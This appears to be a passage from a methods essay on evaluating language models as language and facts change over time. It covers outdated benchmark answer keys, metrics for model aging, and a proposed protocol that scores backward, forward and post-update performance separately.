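Tests with invented words take little effort to make and don't require waiting for the language to change, but a model can pass by copying the definition from the prompt into its answer. Giving a familiar word an invented sense is a harder test, and pairing sentences would also measure whether the model retains the old sense. Suppose the tester tells the model that "lamp" now also means a friend who is always late. One sentence is "our lamp arrived after the film had ended" and the other is "the lamp in the hall needs a new bulb". The model gets credit only if it interprets both correctly. A model that always applies the new sense gets half the sentences right but no pairs, and so does one that ignores the definition. Random guessing between the two senses gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

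Even this test provides little evidence about how models handle real slang, which they usually encounter without a definition but with hints about who uses it and why. It works best as a controlled supplement to tests on dated text.

### Answer keys age too

Another problem with reusing old test questions is that the answers can change. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the time-sensitive questions from five question sets and compared the answer keys with answers they retrieved from the web in July 2025. One key still listed China as the country with the most people, although the answer is now India.

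| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated keys among these | Outdated keys in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| NaturalQuestions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The last column multiplies the two before it, and it is the one that matters for a benchmark's overall score.

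Jiang and colleagues also measured the effect on models. Let $\hat y_i$ be a model's answer to question $i$, $y_i$ the key and $y_i^*$ the current answer. The misleading rate is the share of the $n$ time-sensitive questions on which the model is up to date but the key marks it wrong:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \hat y_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat y_i \neq y_i\}.$$

The alignment gap is the share of answers that match the current facts minus the share that match the answer key. Suppose that, out of a model's 100 answers, 15 match only the current facts, 9 match only the key, 40 match both, and 36 match neither. The misleading rate is 15%, and the alignment gap is $55 - 49 = 6$ points.

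For the eight models in the study, misleading rates ranged from 7.6% to 24.1%, and 70% of the alignment gaps were positive. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and adding these old passages shifted one model back towards old answers, moving its gap from 2.7 points to −12.2.

The figure of 63.8% outdated answer keys for BoolQ cannot be right as it stands. GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. On 17.1% of the questions (the misleading rate), it matched the current answer but not the key, so on the other 60.7% it matched both. At most about 39% of the keys can therefore be outdated, unless the automatic judge that compared the answers was very inconsistent. The numbers would fit if 63.8% were the share of keys that are still correct. Retrieval adds further error, since human checkers found it accurate in only 89.5% of a sample of 105.

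Answer keys for language also become outdated, as the label for "what a gammon" did. Overwriting the old label would remove a test of older usage, so it is better to keep both labels and record the years each applies.

### Measuring how well a model keeps up

Even with a correct key, a falling average is ambiguous, because later text may be harder for every model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose measures that compare an old model with one retrained for the test period. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy on period $\tau$ of a model trained on period $t$, the temporal transfer ratio is

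$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

with any value above 1 counted as 1. Three further measures describe how a model ages:

- The temporal adaptation score divides the old model's average accuracy on later periods by the average accuracy of the retrained models.
- The stability horizon is the longest gap at which the ratio is still at or above a chosen threshold.
- The drift horizon is the first gap at which the accumulated change in the old model's accuracy passes a chosen limit, after subtracting a small allowance for noise in each period.

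Suppose a 2023 model is right 90% of the time on text from 2023, 86% on text from 2024 and 80% on text from 2025, while retrained models reach 89% on the 2024 text and 90% on the 2025 text. The ratios of the 2023 model's accuracy to the retrained models' are 0.97 and 0.89, and the adaptation score is $(86+80)/(89+90) \approx 0.93$. With a threshold of 0.9, the stability horizon is one year. With an allowance of 2 points and a limit of 5, the accumulated change is 2 points after one year and 10 after two, so the drift horizon is two years.

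In a test on school portraits, one model's accuracy was about 99% on portraits from its own period, around 1970, and 77% on later ones, but its adaptation score was about 90%. This implies that retrained models reached about 86% on the later portraits. Roughly 13 of the 22 percentage points lost therefore came from harder data and 9 from the model's age.

A method's adaptation score rises when its retrained models do poorly, which could change how methods rank. On satellite images, a method called Synaptic Intelligence had an adaptation score of 80.1% and ordinary fine-tuning had 75.9%, although fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on later images (27.1% against 26.8%). Comparing every method with the best retrained model from any method would fix this.

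The drift horizon does not use retrained models, so it cannot separate the effect of a model's age from the difficulty of the data. It also counts improvement as drift. Iovine and colleagues tested these measures only on images. All the measures require waiting for the later data, and those that compare against retrained models also require training a model for every period.

### Three systems and three winners

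The invented error rates below, in percent, show how much the choice of test can matter.

| System | Older text | Text at the cutoff | Later text, no update | Later text, after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 20 | 9 |
| B | 11 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| C | 20 | 7 | 18 | 7 |

A test that pools the first two columns, such as a random split over past data, favours A, whose average error is 10.0, compared with 10.5 for B and 13.5 for C. A sealed test uses only the third column and favours B. A leaderboard that accepts only updated systems favours C, which has the lowest error in the last column but by far the highest on older text.

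Which system is best depends on the share $w$ of later text that arrives before the update. The average error on later text is $13w + 11(1-w) = 11 + 2w$ for B and $18w + 7(1-w) = 7 + 11w$ for C. These are equal at $w = 4/9$, so C is better than B when $w$ is below about 44%, and B is better above that. A always has 2 points more error than C on later text.

Counting older text can change whether B or C is the better choice. If a quarter of the later text arrives before the update, B averages 11.5 on later text and C averages 9.75. But B has the lower total error once older text makes up more than about 16% of all the text the system handles. This assumes that the update doesn't change performance on older text, which a real test would have to check.

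### A protocol with separate scores

No single design supplies all these numbers, but a combination can:

1. Fix the cutoff, the training budget and the scoring rules in advance, and choose all settings using text from before the cutoff.
2. Measure backward performance on several earlier periods, with labels that reflect the usage of each period.
3. Save every system and measure forward performance on several later periods without updating it. Report each period separately, since, as Thomas and colleagues found, recent scores predict the next one better than a pooled average does.
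4. Give every system the same new data and the same budget for an update. Then test it on text newer than the update data, and repeat the test on older text to measure forgetting.
5. Report the cost of the update in labels, computation and days from the change in language to a working new version.
6. Where language is the target, hold facts fixed. Use tasks whose answers do not depend on the date, compare sentences that differ in one word, and supply any new facts the model needs in the prompt.

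For each period, the evaluation should include a reference model trained on text from that period, to show how hard the text is. The prompt should also explain unfamiliar things the text mentions, such as a new illness. A model whose training data doesn't mention an illness will have trouble interpreting its name for reasons that have little to do with English. If the model still misinterprets the name after the prompt explains the illness, the problem is more likely to be linguistic.

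The results should stay in separate columns so that developers can weight them by their own mix of old and new text and their update schedule, as in the comparison of B and C.

### Whether frequent updates make forward scores unnecessary

One could object that the third step measures something developers no longer need. TiC-LM showed that monthly updates with some replay can nearly match repeated retraining on older text with less than half the compute. A search tool can supply the meaning of a word that appeared yesterday. Forecasting methods have produced small or uncertain gains on text, and no method could have foreseen "long covid". On this view, developers should spend their money on faster updates and judge systems only after updating them.

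The objection is right about some systems. If C's developer can update it within days and it rarely handles older text, its poor forward score hardly matters. But labels for new text may arrive much later than the text itself. According to IEEE, a review of the field calls delayed labels the main practical obstacle for methods that detect drift from a system's errors. Methods that compare only the inputs avoid this delay, but they can miss changes in how the same sentence should be labeled. If labels take three months to arrive and the developer retrains monthly, the newest labeled text used to train the system is on average three and a half months old.

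Some systems also cannot change that often. A model on an offline device stays as it is, and a hospital may have to approve every new version of a clinical tool. Search helps only if the system uses it when needed and finds an up-to-date page.

Harm can also occur before even a fast update arrives. At the German newspaper, the older classifier's disadvantage more than doubled within a month when the pandemic began, so a monthly update could have come too late to prevent much of the damage. Suppose systems A and B each process 10,000 comments a day and wait 30 days for an update. With the error rates above, A makes 700 more mistakes a day than B, or 21,000 in total. After the update, A makes 200 fewer a day, so it catches up only if language doesn't shift again for another 105 days.

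Forward robustness is therefore worth more effort the longer the wait for an update and the more serious an error would be. This is also a reason to report the update time next to the scores.

### Which parts researchers have tried

TiC-LM comes closest to the full protocol because it scores regularly updated models separately on backward, at-cutoff and forward evaluations. But it does not isolate changes in word meaning, and because its updates need no human labels, it cannot measure how long labels take to arrive.

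Holzinger and Colletti report the same three kinds of score for classifiers, but they leave retraining under a fixed budget to future work. Hammoud and colleagues imposed such a budget and scored adaptation and retention separately, but on photos rather than text. Tan and colleagues tested models on newly published text without updating them, though their results cover a single month.

Researchers have tried the language controls in separate studies. Agarwal and Nenkova used tasks whose labels do not depend on the date, and Zheng and colleagues used sentence pairs that differ in one expression. Neither study checked whether a system still understood the older senses after an update. That check and the delay and cost of new labels are the parts of the protocol with the least evidence.
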